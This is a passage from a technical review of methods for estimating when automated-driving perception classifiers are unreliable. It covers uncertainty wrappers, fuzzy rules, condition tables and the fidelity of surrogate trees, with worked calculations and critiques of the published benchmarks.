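Kläs and colleagues use the same formula with s = 0.05% in their stop sign example. A leaf with a bound of 0.2% then gets a combined uncertainty of 0.25%. A leaf with a bound of 0.01% gets 0.06%, and it loses most of the benefit of its 69,000 error-free images because no leaf can have a combined uncertainty below s.

The weak point is the source of s. Kläs and colleagues say s usually can't be derived from statistics alone, and suggest combining fleet data with cautious expert estimates. The combined u therefore depends partly on judgement, even if it is given to four decimal places in the safety case.

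A GPS check can detect that the car has crossed a border, and developers can estimate how often the check works, but it can't detect a new sign design inside Germany. Methods that compare current images with the training data might detect one, but Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify a detection rate for them, because measuring it would require the unfamiliar images that are by definition missing. They recommend using these methods as a last line of defence and leaving them out of the calculation.

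Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, try to produce a continuous value for this part of the wrapper. They measure the statistical distance between a batch of current inputs and the training data. Using German traffic signs, they build batches with a growing share of synthetically corrupted images and fit a curve that predicts the share of misclassified images from the distance. They set the uncertainty to 0 below the smallest distance seen during calibration and to 1 above the largest.

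This is better than a fixed alarm threshold because the car can, for example, be more cautious near a school. But the curve estimates how many readings in a batch are wrong, not the probability s that the car is outside the scope, and rain can cause errors well inside the scope. The method also needs a full batch of readings. Farhad and colleagues needed about 140 samples on synthetic driving data, so a single strange sign would probably go unnoticed.

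### One image or ten

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* tests the wrapper on runs of ten images of the same sign. All the images counted as inside the scope, so the experiment tests the tree without the scope check. C misread 7.89% of the images. When the car used the most frequent reading so far, the error rate averaged 5.57% over the run and fell to 3.69% by the tenth image.

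The combined reading needs its own uncertainty. Multiplying the uncertainties of the images would be right if the errors were independent. Two images with an uncertainty of 5% each would then give 0.25%. But if dirt on the lens caused both errors, the true figure could be close to 5%. Other simple options are to take the highest or lowest uncertainty in the run.

A second tree also uses the history of the run. Its extra factors are the share of readings that agree with the current majority, the number of images so far, the number of different classes C has output, and the summed certainty of the agreeing readings. The table compares the methods. A constant estimate equal to the average error rate would have a Brier score of 0.0726 for single images and 0.0526 for majority readings. Overconfidence is the part of the Brier score that comes from uncertainties below the observed error rates.

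| Reading | Source of the uncertainty | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Tree | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Majority | Tree, current image only | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Majority | Product over the run | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Majority | Highest in the run | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Majority | Lowest in the run | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Majority | Second tree with history | 0.0356 | 0 |

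The product has a slightly better Brier score than the tree for the current image, but its overconfidence is more than a hundred times as high. An auditor who looked only at the Brier score would prefer the more dangerous method. Taking the highest uncertainty is safe but so pessimistic that a constant estimate would have scored better.

The second tree performed best. It assigned its lowest uncertainty, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, to 65.9% of the cases. The single-image tree's lowest uncertainty was more than twice as high and applied to just over half as many cases. Two of the four extra factors, the share of agreeing readings and their summed certainty, were enough to produce the full improvement.

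The obvious alternative to the wrapper is the classifier's own confidence. In an earlier comparison with ensembles of networks, IESE found the wrapper especially useful when training data were limited. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared the wrapper with conformal prediction and with an uncertainty estimate from inside the model. The wrapper's uncertainties for single outputs were the best calibrated of the three. Both comparisons come from IESE, which developed the wrapper, so a manufacturer should repeat them on its own classifier before relying on them.

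### Softer boundaries

A tree's uncertainty scores jump at the boundaries between leaves. If the tree splits on whether a pedestrian is closer than 15 metres, a change from 14.9 to 15.1 metres can alter the score sharply, although the image looks almost the same. Each leaf's bound can still be correct on average. But if the monitor's threshold lies between the two leaves' scores, a little noise in the distance measurement is enough to make the monitor switch between accepting and rejecting.

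*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* tests five ways to smooth the jumps in the uncertainty estimate at a tree's boundaries. A random forest averages many trees. A fuzzy tree sends each case down several branches with different weights, so a pedestrian near a boundary counts partly as near and partly as far. A soft tree does the same but sets the weights with an S-shaped curve. The other two methods average several fuzzy trees or several soft trees.

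The experiment used pedestrian detection in a driving simulator, with about 1.2 million cases for training and 400,000 each for calibration and evaluation. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped enough with the pedestrian's true position. A constant estimate would have had a Brier score of 0.203. The ordinary tree reached 0.122 and the random forest 0.119. The fuzzy methods scored about 0.137, and the soft ones 0.163.

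The researchers also report much worse calibration for all five smoothed methods. The calibration part of the Brier score was 0.0007 for the ordinary tree but 0.113 for the random forest, and they consider the forest less attractive for this reason. That comparison is probably unfair. The calibration part compares each score with the error rate of the cases that share it. An ordinary tree gives many cases the same score, but a smoothed method can give almost every case its own. The error rate of a single case is either 0 or 1, so even a well-calibrated score of 0.1 looks wrong. This explanation fits the soft tree's result, where the calibration part makes up practically all of the Brier score. Grouping similar scores would have given a fairer comparison.

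Smoothing also makes the error bound harder to justify in a safety case. The bound in an ordinary leaf is computed from a specific set of calibration cases, which an auditor can recount. A smoothed score blends several leaves and isn't computed from a single such set, so the binomial bound doesn't apply to it without further proof.

### How much the tree explains

A person can follow one path through a tree of depth eight to see why a reading got its score. To check the whole tree, they may have to read 256 rules with up to eight conditions each. In a fuzzy or soft tree of that depth, all 256 leaves could contribute to a single score.

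The tree's questions also need answers while the car is driving. A rain sensor can measure rain, but no sensor measures dirt on a distant sign, so the developer may have to train a neural network to recognise it. The tree then depends on another component that nobody can interpret. Suppose a rain detector misses 30 of the 100 rainy readings in the earlier example. The "dry" leaf then contains those 30 as well as the 900 dry readings. With C's error rates of 1% in dry weather and 20% in rain, the leaf has 15 errors in 930 cases, or 1.6%. If the developer calibrated the tree with the detector's own answers, the leaf's error rate will be right, but its "dry" label will be misleading. If the developer used the true weather from a simulator, the leaf will show 1%, which is too low for the actual car.

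The pedestrian experiment has a related difficulty. The simulator recorded the distance and visibility of every pedestrian, including those the detector missed. When a real car misses a pedestrian, it has no detection box from which to measure the distance and no output to attach a score to.

Even with perfect knowledge of the factors, the tree may explain little. In the traffic sign study, differences between the leaves accounted for only about 10% of the variation between right and wrong readings of single images. The rest was within the leaves, where the tree treats all readings alike. The pedestrian tree accounted for 40%, with the help of information from the simulator. Accounting for all the variation isn't realistic, but 10% means that the listed factors miss most of what makes one sign harder to read than another.

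The second tree raised the share to 34% for majority readings, largely by using the agreement among C's readings. Its explanation might therefore be "eight of ten readings were the same" where the first tree's would have included rain. An engineer can still understand this explanation but learns less from it about what to repair. C can also misread a sign consistently, for instance because of a sticker on it, and this tree would then give the wrong reading a good score.

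*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) also uses factors computed from the data, in wrappers around classifiers that identify types of blood cell. Blood samples have no equivalent of weather, so the factors are properties such as how many similar cells the sample contains. For one cell type, even the simplest tree reduced the Brier score from 0.0047 for a constant estimate to 0.0031. But the 2.3 million calibration cells came from only 33 blood samples, so they may not be independent, which is also a concern with the 392 signs.

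Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project that applied the wrapper to an existing AI component of the automotive engineering company IAV. A company outside the institute has therefore used the method, but the description gives no error rates or other measurements.

An auditor can look for missing factors by examining the wrong readings in a leaf one by one. If many of them involve signs with stickers or signs half hidden by branches, the developer should add that factor, grow the tree again and calibrate it on new images. The old calibration images are no longer suitable because their errors have influenced the choice of questions.

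## Fuzzy rules and tables of reliability by driving condition

Fuzzy rules let a reading belong partly to several groups, so its score changes gradually between them, whereas a decision tree puts each reading into exactly one leaf. A table by driving condition is simpler than either. Engineers choose the conditions in advance, such as rain at night, and count how often the classifier was right in each. The rules and the table are both surrogates of the errors. The main studies of both use object detectors and count missed objects as wrong outputs.

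### Behaviour oracles

Developers can also use an opaque model to predict how conditions will affect a detector. In *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Langford (2022) calls such a model a behaviour oracle and tests it on the KITTI and Waymo road-image datasets. To train an oracle, developers add simulated effects such as blur to the images, run the detector on them and record how much worse it performs. The oracle learns to predict whether the detector's behaviour will be, for example, reliable, degraded or unreliable.

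Simulation lets developers include conditions that their test cars never encountered. Langford also used an evolutionary search to find simulated raindrops that affected an image classifier in as many different ways as possible. After 30 generations, large drops near the centre of the image gave the widest range of results. The search also found conditions that caused more misclassifications than randomly generated ones did.

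*MoDALAS*, by Langford, Chan and colleagues, uses oracles while the vehicle is running, so that the vehicle relies on a learned component only in contexts comparable to those its developers validated. But the oracle is itself a black box. An auditor could train a decision tree on its predictions as a surrogate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, by Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, needs no surrogate because it uses fuzzy rules instead of the oracle.

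### How the rules grow from errors

The researchers ran YOLOv5, a publicly available object detector, on BDD100K, a large collection of road images from varied weather, places and times of day. They used 6,127 images to train the rules and 2,626 for validation. Eight attributes describe the conditions in each image: weather, type of scene, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness, and yes-or-no labels for blur and low contrast. The researchers also recorded whether the detector missed an object in each image.

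The method collects similar conditions into groups. Each group has a prototype, which is the average of its members. A new image belongs to the group to a degree μ between 0 and 1:

μ = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²)

Here d is the distance between the new image's conditions and the prototype, and σ² is the average squared distance of the group's members from the prototype. For example, if a group is defined by brightness alone, with a prototype of 18 and a σ of 10, an image with a brightness of 18 has a membership of 1. Membership falls to 0.5 at a brightness of 28, 0.1 at 48, and about 0.01 at 118.

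Each group has one rule of the form "IF the conditions resemble this prototype, THEN the misperception score is a₀ + a₁ × brightness + a₂ × contrast" and so on through all the attributes. With eight attributes, a rule has nine coefficients.

The model learns its rules from one image at a time. It predicts whether the detector missed something, then compares the prediction with the record and updates its running accuracy. If the conditions fit an existing group, the algorithm adjusts that group's prototype and coefficients. Otherwise it starts a new group. It also merges or removes groups that contribute little. When the accuracy is good enough for the application, a person reviews the result. An expert can also start the model with a prototype image of, for instance, a situation known to be difficult.

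The distance d is somewhat difficult to audit. It needs numbers, but weather and scene are words, and the paper does not explain how to convert them. The scale of each attribute also affects the groups. Two of the published prototypes differ by 93 in brightness, 1.1 in contrast and 0.36 in clearness. Unless the researchers rescaled these values, brightness accounts for more than 99.9% of the squared distance across these three attributes, and contrast and clearness have almost no effect on which group an image joins.

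The formula also never gives a membership of zero. The paper defines a group's members as all conditions with a membership above zero, so every image belongs to every group. An error rate for a single group only makes sense if each image counts towards one group, such as the nearest. Anyone recounting the errors needs to know how the developer assigned images to groups.

The paper adds a margin to each group's error rate to allow for sampling error. The margin is proportional to √(e(1 − e)/n) for an error rate e in n images, so it is zero for any group without errors, and five error-free images would give an upper bound of 0%. The binomial bound used in the uncertainty wrapper is far more sensible, giving 45% for the same five images at 95% confidence.

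### Ten groups and an ODD text

Training produced ten groups. The rules classed the detector as reliable in eight of them, including clear city streets in daytime, overcast city streets at dawn or dusk, and snowy city streets in daytime. They classed it as unreliable in the other two. The researchers turned this into an ODD description in the format of ISO 34503, an international standard for such texts. In plain words, it reads:

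- Weather: clear, snowy, overcast or partly cloudy.
- Scene: city street or highway.
- Time of day: daytime, dawn or dusk, or night.
- Excluded: clear city streets at night with brightness 18.167, contrast 2.18 and clearness 0.12.
- Excluded: overcast city streets in daytime with brightness 111.2, contrast 3.284 and clearness 0.48.

This is easy to read but hard to apply, because each exclusion is a single point with no range around it. An engineer who takes the text literally would exclude almost nothing, since hardly any image has a brightness of exactly 18.167. Excluding every clear city street at night would rule out conditions that may be reliable under the rules. The fuzzy groups have a width, σ, but the ODD text omits it.

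It is also surprising that the detector should be reliable in snow and at dusk but not on an overcast day. Traffic may explain this, because the study counts the detector as wrong on an image if it missed an object, and a busy street has more objects to miss. The number of objects is not among the eight attributes, so its effect would appear in the rules as an effect of light or weather. An auditor could check this by comparing the number of objects per image across the ten groups.

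The excluded night-time prototype has the same brightness (18.16), contrast (2.18) and clearness (0.12) as a training image that the paper uses as an example and labels "highway" and "daytime". If they are the same image, at least one set of labels is wrong. Even if they are different images, a daytime image that dark would be unusual.

### A benchmark that does not add up

Salvi, Weiss and Trapp then used the rules as a runtime monitor and compared them with three other classifiers trained on the same data, and with a monitor that rejects images at random. Naive Bayes is a simple statistical classifier that treats the attributes as independent. The table gives the published results for the three monitor measures defined earlier. The sums and the last column are calculated from those results.

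| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Sum of the two | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2018 | 0.1942 | 0.396 | 0.2357 | 46% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.1846 | 0.2902 | 0.475 | 0.2082 | 47% |
| Decision tree | 0.1935 | 0.2209 | 0.414 | 0.2064 | 48% |
| Neural network | 0.0327 | 0.4422 | 0.475 | 0.0497 | 40% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.0175 | 0.3968 | 0.414 | 0.0145 | 55% |

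The fuzzy rules have the lowest safety gain of the five, less than a tenth of the random monitor's. Their availability cost is also the lowest, but mainly because they rarely intervene.

By the definitions of Guerin and colleagues, safety gain and residual hazard should have the same sum for every monitor of the same detector, as they do in the runway study by Dario and colleagues. Here the sum ranges from 0.396 to 0.475, so there is a mistake in these results.

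The likely cause is that the rows use different totals. The researchers kept only the validation images inside the new ODD, about 2,290 (87%) of the 2,626. If the figures for the tree and the fuzzy rules are fractions of all 2,626 images, and those for naive Bayes and the neural network are fractions of 2,291, all four rows correspond to the same 1,088 images with a missed object. The random row gives only 1,040, so it probably contains a further error.

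Whether the fuzzy rules appear to beat random rejection depends on the total number of images. On this reconstruction, the rules rejected 84 images, and the detector was wrong on 46 of them. If the detector was wrong on 1,088 of 2,291 images overall, rejecting 84 at random would catch about 40 errors, and chance could easily explain the difference. If the total was 2,626, random rejection would catch only about 35, and the rules would look clearly better than random. The smaller total is more plausible because the paper reports filtering the images.

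Salvi, Weiss and Trapp attribute the low safety gain to the ODD, arguing that the detector already works reliably inside it and leaves little for a monitor to improve. But the detector missed something in nearly half of these images, and the fuzzy rules caught about 4% of those errors, so there was plenty of room for improvement. "Reliable" in the ODD text apparently means only that the rules did not predict a miss.

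A second comparison counted only hazardous misperceptions, meaning here a failure to detect a stopped car in the region ahead. The published fractions correspond to 13 such images, and the fuzzy rules caught none of them. This is weak evidence against the rules, because a monitor that rejects 84 images at random would also miss all 13 about six times in ten. But the result contradicts the claim in the abstract that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the monitors it was compared with.

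The neural network caught 11 of the 13 hazardous images, but it rejected about 77% of all images, and random rejection at that rate would catch about 10. In the first comparison, it had rejected only about 8%. The researchers presumably retrained it in between, and its results seem to depend heavily on the training. With only 13 hazardous images, the experiment could hardly have shown which monitor was best.

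The rules may still be useful for finding conditions that deserve closer inspection, but the benchmark does not justify using them to determine when a vehicle should rely on its detector.

### An opinion for each situation

CUBICS is Herd and colleagues' table of driving situations. They express each situation's count of successes and failures as an "opinion" in subjective logic, a form of probability calculus that tracks how much evidence there is as well as what it supports.

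An opinion has three parts that add up to 1. Belief b is the weight of evidence that the component works, disbelief d is the weight of evidence that it fails, and uncertainty u is the weight not yet assigned to either. For r successes and s failures:

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a standard starting weight. Without any data, u is 1. The expected probability of success is E = b + a × u, where a is the base rate, the probability assumed before seeing any data. With a = 0.5, E equals (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), which is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts.

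The researchers trained a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K and tested it on the dataset's 10,000 validation images. They measured recall, the share of people in the images that the detector found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
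| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.578 | 0.416 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.208 | 0.708 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The best argument for a table is that the pooled figure of 0.653 hides the poor result in fog, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in that row.

Herd and colleagues suggest improving the detector where both recall and uncertainty are low, and testing more where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is high. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, although its estimated recall of 25% is too low to be adequate. If the 22 cases are independent, the true recall is between 10% and 44% with 95% probability, well below the 65% for clear days. More testing would make the estimate more precise but would probably not raise it to an adequate level.

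However, the cases may not be independent. Each case is a person, and all 22 may come from just a few images. A single image of a distant crowd could account for most of the misses. An auditor should ask for the number of images in each row, and preferably the number of separate drives.

In the row for clear days, the detector misses 35% of people, about the same as in all situations together. Weather and time of day therefore explain little of its overall error rate. Many of the missed people are probably far away or partly hidden, but the table has no column for distance or occlusion. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster in conditions the table does not separate, such as dark clothing at night.

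The base rate matters only in sparse rows. Changing a from 0.1 to 0.9 moves expected recall from 0.217 to 0.283 in fog and leaves it at 0.650 on clear days. The most extreme row, trucks on foggy nights, contains one truck, which the detector missed. Its expected recall E is 0.333, with an uncertainty u of 0.667. This is more sensible than concluding from one truck that recall is zero, but it is also higher than the 0.25 for people in fog, purely because there is less evidence. An empty row would get 0.5. A monitor that applied a threshold to E alone could therefore rate the detector as more reliable in conditions where nobody had tested it, so it also needs a separate limit on u.

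### Adding up the rows

CUBICS also combines the rows into one overall opinion, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. For people, the expected recall is 0.6532, the same as the pooled figure, because the weights come from the same images as the successes and failures. The calculation becomes useful when the operational profile changes, as in the earlier example of the town with more rain.

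The method builds the profile by multiplying separate beliefs about each condition to get the probability of a combination, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. Suppose 2% of driving takes place in fog and 10% at dawn or dusk. Multiplying gives 0.2% for both together. But if half of the driving in fog takes place at dawn or dusk, the correct figure is 1%, five times as much. Counting how often each combination occurs avoids this problem.

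The combined opinion has an uncertainty of 0.00174, about 21 times that of the pooled count. Herd and colleagues take this as a sign that pooling makes the result look too certain, but much of the increase may reflect the number of rows. A row with n of the N cases has a weight of n/N and an uncertainty of about 2/n, so it adds about 2/N to the weighted average, whatever its size. This is about the same as the uncertainty of the entire pooled count. A table of 21 rows with many cases in each would therefore have about 21 times the pooled uncertainty, and splitting each row in two would double it without any change in the evidence. An auditor should not read the combined uncertainty as a margin of error for the overall recall.

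### When the condition itself is uncertain

A car can't always identify the driving condition with certainty, so CUBICS splits each observation among the possible conditions. If a failure occurs when the car estimates that rain is 80% likely and dry weather 20% likely, the method adds 0.8 failures to the row for rain and 0.2 to the row for dry weather.

This seems fair, but it gives biased results even when the car's beliefs about the weather are correct. In the earlier example, C reads 99% of signs correctly in dry weather and 80% in rain. Suppose half of all signs appear in rain, and a rain sensor is right 80% of the time, independently of C's errors. When the sensor reports rain, C is right on 83.8% of signs, because some of them are in fact dry. When the sensor reports dry weather, C is right on 95.2%. Fractional updating mixes these two figures once more:

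rain row = 0.8 × 83.8% + 0.2 × 95.2% = 86%

dry row = 0.8 × 95.2% + 0.2 × 83.8% = 93%

More data doesn't correct the row for rain, which stays 6 percentage points too high while its uncertainty falls towards zero. The engineer can do better by recording the results according to what the sensor reported. If the sensor's error rate is known, the two observed figures give two equations, and solving them yields the correct 80% and 99%.

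The experiments in the paper did not reveal this problem. One simulated 5,000 cycles in eight situations with fixed failure rates, and the estimates settled on the correct values. But the simulation provided the true situation every time, so no observation was split. The experiment with road images took the situation from the BDD100K labels.

### Clear days filed under fog

Herd and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by moving between 0% and 50% of the clear-day cases into rows for worse conditions, such as fog at dawn. They report that the expected recall in those rows predictably rose, but that uncertainty also increased with the share of wrong labels. They conclude that mislabelling mainly makes the rows more alike and does not lead to overconfidence.

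This contradicts their own formula, in which uncertainty depends only on the number of cases and so falls whenever cases are added, whether or not they belong. The table shows the formula's results for the published counts. The last column gives the range that contains the true recall with 95% probability if all the labels are correct and the cases are independent.

| Clear-day cases filed under fog | Cases in the fog row | Expected recall | Uncertainty | 95% range |
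|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 10% to 44% |
| 1% | 64 | 0.51 | 0.030 | 39% to 62% |
| 10% | 446 | 0.63 | 0.004 | 58% to 67% |

Putting 10% of the clear-day cases in the wrong row creates false confidence, because the detector then appears to work almost as well in fog as in sunshine and the evidence appears strong. Herd and colleagues are right that uncertainty stays higher in the fog row than on clear days, but this offers little reassurance when the fog row's uncertainty has fallen to about a twentieth of its original value.

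Misplacing even 1% of the 4,242 clear-day cases in the fog row seriously distorts that row, because it adds 42 cases, nearly twice as many as the 22 real ones. Rare conditions are especially vulnerable to this error because even a small fraction of a common condition can outnumber them. The reverse error does much less harm. Moving all 22 fog cases into the clear-day row would change that row's recall by only about 0.2 percentage points.

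Fractional updating doesn't prevent this. If the car assigns a 1% probability of fog to each clear-day case, the fractions also add up to 42 cases in the fog row.

Small rows are quick to check. An auditor can look at all the images behind 22 cases in a few minutes and remove those without fog. For larger rows, the auditor can relabel a random sample and estimate how many cases belong in other rows. A safety case that relies on a good result in a rare condition should include such a check.

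### Choosing between trees, rules and tables

A table is the easiest of the three to check. Each row has a plain description and two counts, and anyone with the labelled images can recount them. This is practical for a few dozen rows but not for thousands. A tree limits the number of groups by splitting only where it helps, but a person has to follow a chain of questions to understand each group. The fuzzy rules have only ten prototypes, each with an example image, which help a person understand roughly what the monitor has learned. The prototypes are not enough to work out the monitor's score by hand, because the score for a single image blends several rules and the ten rules have 90 coefficients between them.

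Tables need the most data because every combination of conditions needs its own. The traffic sign study set a minimum of 200 cases per leaf. To get that many cases of people in fog at dawn or dusk, Herd and colleagues would need about 90,000 images with the same mix of conditions as their 10,000. A tree can merge a sparse group with its neighbour, and the fuzzy method had about 600 training images per group on average. Both methods need less data because they treat different conditions as alike, which can hide local weaknesses like the one seen in the fog row.

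An engineer could start with a table of a few conditions known to matter and grow a small tree within the rows that have plenty of data. The sparse rows would stay separate and keep their high uncertainty, so that nobody mistakes a lack of evidence for a good result.

None of the three handles unforeseen conditions well. A tree sends every input to some leaf, so an image of a sandstorm gets that leaf's score without any warning. In a fuzzy model, the image should have low membership in every group, which could serve as an alarm, but only if the monitor checks the memberships. A model that just averages the rules' scores, weighted by membership, will produce an ordinary-looking score even when all the memberships are tiny.

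A table shows when a known combination of conditions has no data, because the uncertainty for that combination is then 1. But it can't show that a condition is missing if nobody thought to include it. If the weather column offers only clear, overcast, rain, snow and fog, someone will probably file a sandstorm under fog or overcast. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall figure doesn't account for situations nobody has conceived of.

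An auditor can partly test how an estimator handles conditions its developers did not foresee by having a known condition left out on purpose. For example, the developer builds the estimator without snow images and removes snow from the list of attributes. The auditor then runs it on labelled snow images and compares its scores with the classifier's actual errors. If the scores stay high while the error rate rises, the estimator will probably also miss other unforeseen conditions.

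## Measuring how faithfully a surrogate tracks the original

Trees, rules and tables that learn directly from the classifier's errors have no original to match. But an auditor who reads a tree S in place of an opaque estimator R needs to know the tree's fidelity, which is measured in the sign example by the gap |S − R|. Eshbaugh argues in *Faithful to What?* (2025) that fidelity measures agreement with a learned model, not with the data behind the task.

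### Decisions, scores and rankings

If the vehicle uses R only to accept or reject readings, the natural measure is the agreement rate, the share of readings for which S and R fall on the same side of the monitor's threshold. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, define fidelity for class labels in the same way. A useless surrogate can still have a high agreement rate. If R rejects 50 of 1,000 readings, a surrogate that accepts everything agrees with R on 95% of them. It matches all of R's acceptances but none of its rejections, so an auditor should ask for the agreement rate on each. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, mentions such per-class figures for unbalanced data.

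The direction of a disagreement between the reliability estimator and its surrogate tree also matters. When the estimator accepts a reading that the tree rejects, the car acts on the reading, but someone who reads the tree expects it to fall back on a safer action. When the estimator rejects a reading that the tree accepts, the car is more cautious than that person expects.

If the scores themselves matter, two measures are common:

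mean absolute error = average of |S − R|

R² = 1 − [sum of (R − S)²] / [sum of (R − R̄)²]

R² is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that always outputs R̄, the average of R's scores. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² alone, and *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) combines it with weighted absolute and squared errors.

Reporting both R² and the absolute error is sensible because R² depends on how much the original's scores vary across the test images. Suppose the root-mean-square difference between the surrogate S and the original R is 0.02 in all weather. If R's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 over a mixture of weather, R² is 0.96. If the auditor tests only in rain, where the standard deviation is 0.025, R² drops to 0.36 although the errors are the same size. Absolute error can also mislead when R's scores barely vary.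 If R gives nearly every reading about 0.98, a surrogate that always outputs 0.98 has a tiny error but explains none of the variation in R's scores.

Munoz and colleagues propose a relative measure for numerical outputs, 1 minus the average of |R − S| divided by the larger of R and S. This works poorly for probabilities because the fidelity changes when the same outputs are written as probabilities of error. If R is 0.95 and S is 0.80, the fidelity is 0.84, but the corresponding error probabilities, 0.05 and 0.20, give a fidelity of 0.25.

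The definition of "fidelity" needs checking because the term can refer to a loss or an agreement rate. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines it as a loss, so lower values are better. A fidelity of 0.02 is excellent under that definition but terrible as an agreement rate.

The auditor can compare rankings with a rank correlation, which equals 1 if S and R put the readings in the same order, even if their scores are far apart. For example, a surrogate that always outputs half of R's score has a rank correlation of 1 but rejects every reading at a threshold of 0.9. A tree can't reproduce R's order within a leaf, because it gives all readings there the same score.

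All of these figures depend on the inputs. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025), in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation*, make this one of their axioms and illustrate it with the approximation sin x ≈ x, which is off by 0.2% at 0.1 radians and by 19% at 1 radian. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* measures R² on artificially altered copies of one input, which is reasonable for explaining a single prediction. A safety case needs fidelity measured on images that represent the intended use and were not used to grow the tree.

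### Fidelity, simplicity and coverage

A larger tree can follow R more closely but is harder to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the choice as an optimisation problem. In terms of the sign example, the developer chooses the surrogate S that minimises

misfit between S and R on the use set U + λ × size of S

The use set U is the stated set of inputs, and λ is the penalty on complexity. Suppose trees with 8, 64 and 256 leaves have mean absolute errors of 0.030, 0.015 and 0.012. The 64-leaf tree is best if the penalty is 0.0001 per leaf, but the 8-leaf tree is best if it is 0.001. The data don't determine λ, so showing the auditor all three trees and their errors is more transparent.

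Restricting a surrogate to a smaller region of inputs can improve both its fidelity and its simplicity. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) call the region a surrogate is meant to describe its coverage. They trained a neural network on artificial data with two features and picked one point to explain. They drew 2,000 points from a circle around it, fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's outputs, and repeated this with smaller circles. Fidelity generally rose as the circle shrank. One feature had a positive weight in the largest circle but a negative weight in the smaller ones, so the broadest surrogate would have given the wrong direction for that feature's effect at the chosen point.

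A tree that covers only dry motorways in daylight can be good evidence, provided that the safety claim has the same limits. A surrogate is dangerous when it leaves out difficult cases and nobody notices. If S has an error of 0.01 on 90% of readings and produces no output for the rest, the missing 10% could be all the readings taken in rain. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting the share of test cases where the fit is acceptable and flagging regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

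### How many cases a fidelity figure needs

An agreement rate from a sample is only an estimate. Let A be the true rate and Â the rate in n independent cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of independent values between 0 and 1, limits the probability of a large error:

P(|Â − A| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

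With ε = 0.01, this is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 cases. Halving the margin to half a percentage point quadruples the number to about 73,800. The same sample sizes apply to the mean absolute error, because |S − R| also lies between 0 and 1. R² needs another method, such as recalculating it on many random resamples of the data, because it is not an average of this kind.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, an agreement rate near 50%. When S and R agree nearly always, the binomial calculation used for error bounds in the leaves of a tree gives a narrower interval. At 99% agreement, about 400 cases are enough for a margin of roughly one percentage point. But a developer doesn't know the agreement rate in advance, so 18,400 cases is a safe number to plan for.

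The cases must also be independent, but a half-hour drive with 18,000 frames may contain only a hundred different signs. A fidelity test needs no labels, so a fleet can store R and S for one frame per sign over several months.

The calculation assumes that the developer fixed S before the test. If the developer tries 20 trees on the same images and reports the best, that tree's result will partly reflect luck. A simple correction divides the 5% risk of error among the 20 trees, which raises the required sample to about 33,400.

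### Fog at dusk

Suppose an auditor compares accept/reject decisions on 10,000 frames, of which 100 show fog at dusk. S matches R on every frame except those 100, so overall agreement is 99% even though agreement in fog at dusk is 0%. Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 independent frames is 1.4 percentage points, so the auditor could correctly report an agreement of at least 97.6%. A larger sample with the same mixture would narrow the margin without revealing the disagreement in fog at dusk.

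The overall rate is a weighted average,

A = Σ w_c × A_c

where w_c is the share of frames in condition c and A_c is the agreement there. With a weight of 0.01, a complete failure in fog at dusk can lower A by at most one percentage point. The auditor therefore has to look at each A_c separately.

To account for harm when summarising agreement across conditions, the auditor can multiply each condition's weight w_c by the harm of a disagreement there, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If a disagreement in fog at dusk is ten times as harmful as elsewhere, the weighted agreement is 91%; if it is fifty times as harmful, the weighted agreement is 66%. These harm factors rest on judgement, and any weighted average can still hide poor agreement in one condition when agreement in the others is good. A better rule is to require a minimum agreement in every condition and to set it higher where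 disagreements are more dangerous.

Each condition also needs its own confidence interval. If the surrogate and the original agree on none of 100 independent frames in fog at dusk, their true agreement rate in that condition is at most 3% at 95% confidence, which is conclusive. Less extreme results need more data, and the risk that at least one interval is wrong grows with the number of conditions. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) makes the general point that a system-level guarantee must divide its allowed error probability among the separate inferences. The table gives Hoeffding margins at 95% confidence for one condition and for 20 conditions whose intervals must all hold at once.

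| Independent cases per condition | Margin, one condition | Margin, 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±18.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±5.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±1.8 points |
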